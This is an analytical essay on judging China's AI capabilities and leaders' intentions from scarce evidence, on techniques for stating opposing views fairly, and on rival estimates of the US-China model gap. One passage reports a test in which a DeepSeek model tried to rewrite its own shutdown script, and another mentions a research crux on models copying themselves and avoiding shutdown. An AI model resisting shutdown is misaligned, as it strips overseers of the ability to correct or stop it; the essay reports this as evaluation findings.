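# Assessing China's AI capabilities and ambitions under limited information

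## What outsiders can and cannot see of Chinese AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. American companies build most of the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Analysts disagree about how far behind Chinese companies are and what China's leaders want the technology for. Some think the leaders are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, while others think they want to spread useful AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. Some of the evidence on both questions is public and can be checked. Much of the rest is secret, or comes from companies and officials who benefit from a particular interpretation of it.

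### The main actors

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, where the American frontier is largely a contest among three firms. The names that recur in the debate are these:

- DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and publishes its models for anyone to download.
- Moonshot AI is a start-up that makes the Kimi models.
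- Z.ai, whose earlier name was Zhipu, began at Tsinghua University in Beijing.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models, which now surpass Meta's Llama in popularity according to Kyle Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution who testified to Congress in April.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, builds its own models, including the video generator Seedance.
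- Huawei makes about half of the Chinese-designed AI chips sold in China and coordinates many of the factories and toolmakers behind them.
- The State Council is China's cabinet, and issues national plans and regulations.
- The Politburo, some two dozen senior officials of the Communist Party, sets the political line that the ministries follow.
- The military, the People's Liberation Army, answers to the Party and has long sought to use AI for both attack and defence.

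### What is public

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers. As Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and use it as they like, including for cyber attacks. Many Chinese developers release weights together with a detailed technical report. Most of the top American models are closed. Customers use them through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), and the company keeps the weights private.

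Open weights give outsiders their best evidence about capability because testers don't have to rely on the developer's claims. They can run the model on private questions as often as they need, with or without the safety filters that the developer adds on its own servers. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model both ways in November 2026. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

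Model weights, however, don't show how many chips the developer used or who made those chips. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), but outsiders can't confirm this by examining the downloaded weights.

Other public material covers finances and policy. Companies listed on a stock exchange, such as Alibaba, have to file accounts, but unlisted start-ups do not. Ministries publish plans, regulations and drafts for comment, and government bodies post some of their tenders, which invite companies to bid for contracts.

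A patient reader can learn a lot from public sources. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) describe AGI research at state-backed institutes in one inland city, using city government notices, institute websites, local newspapers, a research funder's guide and Baidu's online maps. They located two adjacent computing centres and traced the growth of one from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). They also identified the institutes' directors and found a plan to recruit 200 researchers. But most of this material comes from bodies with an interest in advertising Wuhan's success. A local newspaper's count of more than 1,000 AI companies shows enthusiasm but is weak evidence of the quality of their AI.

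### What is mostly hidden

Nobody outside China has a reliable count of its advanced AI chips, in large part because of American law. In October 2022, and again in October 2023, the US government imposed export controls that restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Chan lists smuggling and the use of computing power located abroad among the likely ways Chinese developers have kept up despite the controls. A company that has bought smuggled chips will not describe them in a technical report. One that legally rents chips in a third country also has reason to keep quiet, since the US government could ban the practice.

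Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not how long the company had already been using it or whether it has kept back a stronger one. Gul says Chinese releases tend to "emerge out of nowhere" and gives the example of Meituan, a food-delivery company. Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of that month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

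A military tender can show what a unit wanted to buy, but it rarely shows what the unit received or how well it worked. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that a draft rule of October 2026 would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. Officials evidently expect such systems to exist, and foreign testers are unlikely to get access to them.

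The leadership's deliberations are the hardest to observe. The Politburo meets in private, and state media publish short summaries that seldom mention arguments or rejected options.

### Why information is scarce

JPMorganChase's analysts point out that the American and Chinese governments, and the companies working under them, have no incentive to disclose progress or constraints. A Chinese developer that announces a breakthrough gives Washington a case for tighter export controls, and one that admits to a shortage of chips shows investors and rivals where it is weak. American companies guard their methods too, so a comparison of the two countries is missing information on both sides.

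Chinese state secrecy also limits what outsiders can see, and it has tightened in steps. On 1 April 2023 the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a portal with an estimated 90% or more of the country's scholarly publications, cut off foreign users from several databases. These included dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* reports that China's internet regulator had already opened a security review of CNKI, citing, among other things, the portal's sensitive information on scientific and technological achievements.

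Later that April, lawmakers widened the anti-espionage law to ban the transfer of any information related to national security. By early May, Wind, China's top financial data provider, had blocked offshore users from records of companies' shareholders and ultimate controllers, according to Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023). BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that two similar registries, Qichacha and TianYanCha, had also stopped working for users outside mainland China. The Wall Street Journal reported that patents and procurement documents were restricted too, according to a summary by investingLive. These are serious losses for the study of AI, because shareholder records help an analyst find out whether a start-up belongs to a state fund or a defence contractor, and procurement documents are one of the few sources of information about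 the military.

The closure was uneven. The Journal found that many foreign think tanks could not renew their Wind subscriptions, but more than ten overseas users told Bloomberg that they had no trouble renewing and could still open everything except the company registry. Some researchers got around the blocks by connecting through a Chinese internet address, and vendors on the shopping site Taobao sold some of the restricted data, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023).

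In 2026 the restrictions extended to foreign travel. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that some leading AI specialists at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies have needed official approval to travel abroad since earlier in the year. By late September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. Bloomberg's anonymous sources did not describe a total ban, and it is unclear how many families the rule affects. Separately, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that State Council rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on citizens who break technology export regulations.

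Visiting China also carries risk. In June 2026, Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan province. The US government says the detention was improper, while China says it suspected the analyst of breaking Chinese law. The case had no reported link to AI, but a foreign researcher planning interviews in Beijing would have to consider it.

### What remains open in 2026

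Outside access to the models themselves also became less certain in 2026. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said officials had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies have had to register exports of those technologies since that day, although the proposal is not yet final.

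The proposal leaves wide exceptions. It exempts technology that developers have already open-sourced or published in academic papers. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, by the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that new open-source releases would qualify for near-automatic licences, and that the controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through APIs, apps and websites. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another developer, had registered for open release within a week. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was allowing the outflow for now while making clear that it could stop it. That fits Webster's reading of a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for openness and, in the next point,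 for security and control.

DeepSeek has since set its own limits. Under a policy of 3 December 2026, it approves hosted services and open weights separately. It compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones in four risk areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control). A model that trails the best downloadable one can be released under standard procedures. One that matches or beats it needs further tests without safety filters and an ethics committee's approval. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its analysis finds a safety margin below critical thresholds, and it does not promise to publish that analysis in full.

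In early December 2026, a foreign analyst can still download strong Chinese models, read the technical reports and follow much of the official policy record. But the DeepSeek policy makes it harder to interpret what it means if the company stops releasing new weights. It may have nothing better to release, or it may have judged its best model too dangerous to publish.

### The DeepSeek surprise

Outsiders have missed some things for reasons other than secrecy. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 performed far closer to the best American models than many observers had thought possible for a Chinese company, and the shock took about $1 trillion off the value of American technology stocks. JPMorganChase describes the release as a "forcing event" that exposed a competition already well under way.

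Foreign analysts could have read about DeepSeek's work before R1, but most were looking elsewhere. DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report in December 2024. Hannas and colleagues note that DeepSeek's earlier work drew little attention outside China.

For William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the main lesson of DeepSeek was that America and its allies "lack a reliable system" for following Chinese work on AI. A 2021 CSET paper had already criticised America's "fragmentary, secrets-based monitoring" of foreign science and warned of technical surprise. It contrasted American intelligence agencies, which use open sources mainly to support classified reporting, with Chinese ones, which turn to open sources first. Hannas, a former CIA officer, told House lawmakers in 2023 that American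 efforts were "frankly pathetic" (The Washington Times, 2023).

The paper asks for more money for the kind of work its authors do, and they cannot see what the classified side of the government knows. But its warning came four years before R1, and the general surprise in January 2025 is what that warning would have led readers to expect.

### Four separate questions

Arguments about Chinese AI often slide between four questions that need different evidence:

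- What can Chinese models do? Tests of released models answer this fairly well, up to the date of the latest release.
- What resources does China have? These include chips, electricity, money and engineers, and the evidence ranges from audited accounts to guesswork.
- What do China's leaders intend? Analysts have to infer this from official texts, spending and regulation.
- What could China achieve if its leaders changed course? This is a forecast, and no document or test can settle it.

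Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal, even though DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about pursuing it. Hannas and colleagues at CSET disagree, holding that the national government shares that aim with the companies and the state institutes. Test scores cannot settle the disagreement, because an excellent model from DeepSeek is evidence about the company's engineers, and the Politburo may have quite different goals.

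Even if Chan is right about China's present intent, that would not limit what China could do later. Chan attributes the industry's focus on efficiency and everyday adoption partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. With more chips, both the companies and the officials might choose differently. One would expect modest spending on very large training runs both from a government with little interest in AGI and from one that wants AGI but cannot get the chips.

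## How to state an opposing view at its strongest

Two analysts can look at the same modest spending on training runs and reach opposite conclusions about what the Chinese government wants. Both conclusions need to be written in a form their defenders would accept before anyone can weigh them against the evidence. Philosophers, psychologists and forecasters have proposed several ways to do this, and researchers have tested some of them.

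### Charity and steelmanning

The simplest method is the principle of charity. A textbook glossary in the University of Arizona's *Straw Man Arguments* explains it as taking even a flawed statement in its most reasonable sense before criticising it. Someone who says that China is racing to AGI may mean that the leadership has ordered a race, or only that some companies are running one, and a charitable critic finds out which before replying.

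The philosopher Daniel Dennett, building on the work of the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, set a higher standard, which is to restate a position so clearly and fairly that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." A steelman, the opposite of a straw man, is the strongest possible version of an argument, and it may contain arguments that the holder never made. Younis (2026) points out in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* that Dennett's rule asks only for accuracy and clarity, though people often treat the two ideas as one.

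Younis also tested how misrepresenting someone's position affects the way people see the speaker. In three experiments, participants read exchanges about charitable giving in which one speaker restated the other's position accurately, misrepresented it or did not restate it at all. Misrepresentation made speakers seem less trustworthy and less reasonable. That gives writers a selfish reason to be fair, although the finding may not apply to more heated settings, such as a congressional hearing on China.

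### The ideological Turing test

Writers who think they have stated an opposing view fairly may be wrong, and the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said in an interview that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, replied on Econlib (2011) with a test modelled on Alan Turing's, in which a computer tries to pass for a human. Caplan would join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room and pose as a liberal. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then take the same test among five libertarians. Caplan added that a fair comparison needs people from the same field.

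The legal scholar Ilya Somin tried a version within days, writing liberal arguments for blog readers. More readers thought the imitation failed than succeeded. But they were on their guard because they already knew he was a libertarian, as he pointed out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011).

Larger tests have hidden the writers' identities. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 experiment in which 902 American partisans each wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party. Half had to write as if they belonged to the other party. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. They did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly written by their own side. The writers' predictions of how well they had done did not correlate with their results.

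Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons on each side of a dispute over veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit. A further 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason written for the side the writer opposed passed if that side's members agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. Between 54% and 71% passed, depending on the group. On a stricter standard, which required raters to agree or strongly agree, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%, largely because non-vegans were lukewarm about the case against veganism even when other non-vegans made it. The researchers had expected people who read about the topic, or often argued with opponents, to do better, but found no sign that they did.

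In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans paid American partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against Obamacare. They did it badly, according to Experimental History.

The successes came on easy versions of the test. The arguments for each American party are familiar, a hundred words leave little room for mistakes, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. Brand and colleagues also edited the reasons before showing them to raters, putting them in the first person and removing insults. An account of why CSET's analysts think Beijing wants AGI would be harder to fake, because it depends on documents that few people have read. Since writers are poor judges of their own success, it makes sense to show a draft to someone who holds the view and will ask difficult questions.

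### Cruxes and adversarial collaboration

A perfect restatement can leave a disagreement exactly where it was. To get further, the two sides can look for a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of someone on either side. Adversarial collaboration makes the search a joint project. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate, pioneered the method out of frustration with rival scholars who talked past each other. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* gives the steps:

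1. The rivals identify exactly where they disagree.
2. They agree on what evidence would settle the matter.
3. They gather that evidence together.
4. They publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on AI risk in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters (generalists with excellent records of prediction) and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts, recommended partly by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant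 had a call with someone from the other camp, and both had to summarise the other's view and propose cruxes.

The project judged a crux by how much its answer could be expected to change people's views. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a certain event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the person's estimate of the risk falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two estimates average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as they must if the person is consistent. The researchers call an event that would change minds dramatically a "red flag", however unlikely it is. A leaked Politburo order for a crash AGI programme would be a red flag and would transform the debate about China, but analysts may never see one.

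Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The best cruxes for skeptics involved lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while those for the concerned group had more to do with progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

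The forecasts hardly changed. The median skeptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lasting disagreement. The researchers found that each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, though some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them. The deeper differences were in their starting assumptions. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory. The concerned group started from the fact that many species have died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

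This result is a problem for another of Caplan's ideas, that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it. Each camp could explain the other's position and still reject it, so the rule counts against both positions.

Disputes about Chinese AI may offer better cruxes than disputes about the year 2100, because a claim about what Beijing is doing now should have visible consequences within a year or two, while an event before 2030 can reveal only so much about 2100. The two sides can agree in advance which budgets, model releases or regulations would support each view, even though they can't run experiments on China's leaders.

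Opponents who collaborate on a study should not expect either side to concede. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the experiences of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results favoured their opponent. All 29 came from projects that had been published or were close to it, so the worst experiences are probably missing. Still, 27 would do it again, and they advise choosing an opponent who is willing to learn, bringing in a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, and writing down the terms before anyone sees the data.

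### ChinaTalk's staged debate

A writer who has no opponent to argue with can write both sides as a dialogue. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, did this in early 2025 with a "Believer", who insists that China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. A footnote defines being "AGI-pilled" as thinking that AI surpassing people at essentially all relevant cognitive work will probably arrive within years rather than decades, a belief that justifies investing heavily in it. That definition helps the Skeptic, because a government that badly wants AGI but expects it to take 30 years would not count as AGI-pilled.

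The dialogue takes the actors one at a time. The two voices' argument about policymakers is largely over official wording, including whether 通用人工智能 in a 2023 Politburo statement means AGI or merely general-purpose AI. When they turn to the labs, the Believer quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng ("Our destination is AGI"), and the Skeptic answers with Robin Li of Baidu, who considers today's best models far from AGI. They also compare Chinese investment with American investment, and a last round deals with chips. Because the dialogue separates these questions, a reader can agree with the Believer about Liang and still side with the Skeptic about the Politburo.

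Each voice has to answer the other's last point. The Skeptic recalls that Baidu waited months in 2023 for permission to release its chatbot to the public, and concludes that Beijing puts control ahead of speed. The Believer accepts the fact but disputes the conclusion, replying that caution is compatible with believing in AGI and that the Chinese thinkers who warn of its dangers evidently take it seriously. The Believer then says that Chinese companies have no clusters of 100,000 chips because American export controls keep them from getting the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them over small sites, many of them underused. The Skeptic thinks China lacks an investor who believes in AGI enough to bring the chips together.

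ChinaTalk then concludes that the Skeptic has the stronger case, above all on government policy. The Believer's best argument is that DeepSeek's success had brought new policy signals, meetings with top leaders and promises of money. ChinaTalk's conclusion could change if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically and changed their tone in public.

A weakness of the format is that the same author writes both sides, so no actual believer had a chance to object. This shows in places. The Skeptic gets the jokes, while the Believer takes a scientist's bold article in the *People's Daily* at face value and then dismisses a vice premier's cautious remark as diplomatic rhetoric. A real defender would want a rule for deciding when officials mean what they say.

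The debate also covers only Beijing's intent, not how Chinese models compare with American ones or whether Beijing could reach AGI if it tried. It describes the situation in early 2025, before the travel approvals for AI specialists and the export controls proposed in October 2026. Each side would now want to cite these as evidence for its own view.

### A procedure to reuse

These methods combine into a routine that works for most views about Chinese AI. The Believer's argument about chips serves as the example.

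1. Write the claim as a single sentence with a date. "Chips are holding China back" is too loose to test. "In early 2025 no Chinese company had a 100,000-chip cluster, and American export controls were the reason" can be right or wrong.
2. Name people who hold it, and check their words. Kyle Chan comes close, but gives scarce computing power as only one reason for the industry's focus on efficiency. That is a more modest claim than the Believer's, and the write-up should keep them apart.
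3. List the premises. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of rival views on AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones to find where they part. Here the factual premises are that the clusters did not exist and that chips were scarce. The causal premise is that companies would have built the clusters if they had had the chips.
4. Mark which premises are observed and which inferred. The missing clusters are close to an observation, though it rests on nobody having reported one. The scarcity is an estimate, since no outsider has a reliable count. What the companies would have done with more chips is an inference, based mostly on what their founders say.
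5. State what the view predicts and what it forbids. If export controls are the only obstacle, large clusters should appear soon after the supply of chips improves. Companies that are free to pool large stocks of suitable chips should not be leaving them idle.
6. Show the result to someone who holds the view, and correct it.

The Skeptic's million scattered chips seem to contradict the Believer's claim. But the claim may still hold in an amended form if the chips belong to rivals that cannot easily combine them, or if they are too weak for the largest training runs. The next step is therefore to investigate who owns the chips and how good they are, which is more useful than finding another quotation from a founder about AGI.

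### When a best case misleads

Steelmanning can produce a view that nobody holds, which Aikin and Casey call an "iron man" in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). In their example, Eric Cantor, a leading Republican congressman, falsely denied in a television interview that President Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him with the better claim that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency. Because the blogger presented this as Cantor's point, the interviewer, who had been right, looked ill-informed.

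The same thing could happen in the dispute between Chan and CSET's analysts if someone softened CSET's view to say that a few officials find AGI interesting, and then accused Chan of attacking a caricature. A writer can avoid this by presenting both the view as its holders state it and an improved version, labelled as the writer's own. The improved version is still worth including because a view can be correct before anyone has argued for it properly. Aikin and Casey also agree that truth emerges best against the toughest opponent, even one the writer has to construct.

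Giving every side its best case can also suggest that the evidence is evenly balanced when it isn't. Aikin and Casey would not rebuild an argument that is clearly unlikely to be relevant or succeed. That is sound advice when the subject is well understood, but it needs care with Chinese AI, because before R1 many observers would have dismissed the claim that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models.

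It is safer to state the opposing case and then say how weak it is. ChinaTalk does this by giving a verdict, and Rosenberg and colleagues do it by giving numbers. Readers who see 0.12% beside 20% will not think that the two camps agree or that both can be right. When the evidence is more complicated, an analyst can use the analysis of competing hypotheses, which scores each piece of evidence against every rival view. Readers also tend to assume that two views given equal space are equally strong, so a view that rests on one ambiguous phrase in a Politburo statement may deserve only a paragraph, even if its rival needs three pages.

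## Three views of how capable Chinese AI is

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. By the end of the month, commentators looking at much the same test results had estimated that China was anywhere from a few weeks to six months behind the American frontier. Some thought the gap mattered less than the model's price.

Those reactions reflect three older views. One camp thinks Chinese developers have nearly caught up. Another expects them to stay several months behind as long as American companies have far more computing power. A third, which includes Kyle Chan, thinks frontier test scores don't measure much of what Chinese developers are good at.

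### Near parity

The case for near parity starts with the rankings. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, tracks how far the best Chinese models score below the best American ones. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026). China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but the figure comes from Bloomberg, and the article also quotes Chinese specialists on their country's weaknesses.

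Several companies produced those results. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through many steps with little supervision. K3 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came out in July, and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst, took K3 as evidence that Z.ai's success "was not a one-off". Gul adds that China would still be at the frontier if one or two of its companies failed badly.

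Outsiders have also underestimated China before. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. DeepSeek's R1 cut the estimates to months, and Chow wrote that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the lead to weeks. (Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post.) Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes the report's argument that K3 had disproved the common view that China was six to eight months behind. But Fedasiuk also told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

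If outsiders keep overestimating China's lag, their next estimate is probably too long as well. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University dean, told China Daily that the gap was two to three months, or roughly one generation of models. With a gap that small, the leader at any time may simply be whichever developer released a model most recently. If this view is right, a Chinese model should take first place on a broad ranking by the end of 2027, and Chinese models should match each new level of American capability within about three months.

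K3 came close to passing that test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, ranked it third in the world, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one of the company's tests of practical work, K3 had an Elo rating (a measure borrowed from chess) of 1668, against 1760 for Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, K3 would win about 37% of head-to-head comparisons with Fable 5. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, scored 1190 and would win about 4%.

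Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that users see, and declared America's commanding lead "gone". The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* found the top American companies "slightly ahead", though not comfortably, and noted that K3 did considerably worse on the overall text ranking than on coding. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called K3 a true frontier model but still put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine.

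The best reply is that K3's position did not last. By mid-September Artificial Analysis ranked it ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Rank does not measure how much better the newer models are, and older American models lose places in the same way. Still, American companies took only two months to fill the top of the table again. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

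Moonshot also admitted in its announcement that its model had a "noticeable gap in user experience" with the two leading American models, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. MarketWatch also reported that critics accused Chinese developers of "benchmaxxing", or training models to do well on well-known tests. The admission deserves more weight than the accusation because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

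### A lasting lag

People who expect a lasting lag accept that China follows quickly, but they stress that it is still following. In an interview carried by NetEase, Kai-Fu Lee, the Taiwanese-born investor and AI entrepreneur, said the first moon landing is the hardest because once someone has shown that a route works, others can find their way even without the details. This explains why the lag stays short and why it does not vanish, since a follower needs someone to go first. Lee thought the lag had shrunk to three months when DeepSeek released R1, had since grown to perhaps 12 months as Google's Gemini pulled ahead, and averaged about six.

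People who hold this view also trust private tests more than public rankings, because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen. K3 has done worse in government tests than in the rankings. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found it significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind overall and more likely six. He thought it did better on benchmarks than it would in practical use.

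The last premise concerns computing power. Lin Junyang, known in English as Justin Lin, was technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models when he told a Beijing audience in January 2026 that American computing power might be ten to a hundred times China's. More importantly, Lin said that OpenAI and others put a huge share of theirs into research on the next generation, while Chinese companies use most of what they have to serve existing customers. If that is right, the American lead should compound, because companies with spare computing power can run more of the experiments needed to build better models.

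On this view, the lag should stay at four months or more through 2027, and the next big change in how developers build AI should come from an American company. Ahmed (2026) is more pessimistic about China, warning in late November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and an American crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

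The past four years fit this argument poorly. American companies have had more and better chips since the first export controls in October 2022, yet most estimates of the lag have fallen. According to The Decoder, the British government's AI Security Institute put open models six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and has since revised that to four to seven months. Private tests do not all favour American models either. K3 came second on Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks.

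Estimates of the lag can shrink without Chinese models catching up, if AI progress speeds up. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 says in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's (2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8). If the doubling time were eight months, the same disadvantage would be a lag of a year. Mowshowitz refers to this faster progress in saying that the months are "denser now".

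### What Justin Lin was asked

Lin also gave the most quoted forecast by a Chinese insider, on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit organised by Tsinghua University and Z.ai. Asked about the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years, he answered "Below 20 percent", according to Liu's CNN analysis, *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Business Today (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, gives a narrower version of the question, in which a Chinese company would have to leapfrog OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs".

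ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) includes an abridged translation of the exchange. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked for the probability that the leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and added that this was already very optimistic. The question does not include the condition about fundamental breakthroughs.

Lin was therefore estimating the chance that a Chinese company would hold first place some time between 2029 and 2031, not the size of the gap or the chance that China would draw level. If a Chinese company trailed by two weeks for the whole period, the answer would still be "no", so someone who believes in near parity could accept Lin's number. The estimate also predates K3 by six months.

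Lin had reasons both to overstate and to understate his estimate. He called the question "dangerous" and said that speakers at such events are not supposed to be negative about everything. But Chinese AI companies also gain from sounding short of resources, and the moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power.

Not all the other panellists agreed with him. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the probability "quite high", provided China could make its own lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), develop a stronger market for business software and find more people willing to take risks. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, suspected the gap might even be widening, because most of the best American models are closed. A writer who cites Lin to show what Chinese insiders think should also cite Yao.

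### The wrong yardstick

Chan instead starts by asking what a country gets out of AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. It accepts that they will probably lag in computing power for the foreseeable future, and that some of their performance may come from distillation. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* compares the most influential Chinese view of AI to the usual view of electricity, that the gains go to those who find uses for it. The essay warns that Americans who grade the race by their "own preferred rubric" are "primed to be surprised once again".

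The evidence that Chinese models cost less is fairly strong. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. Fortune (2026) said DeepSeek's V4, unveiled in April, performed at the frontier for a very low price. K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 and beat it on Arena's text ranking, according to Axios.

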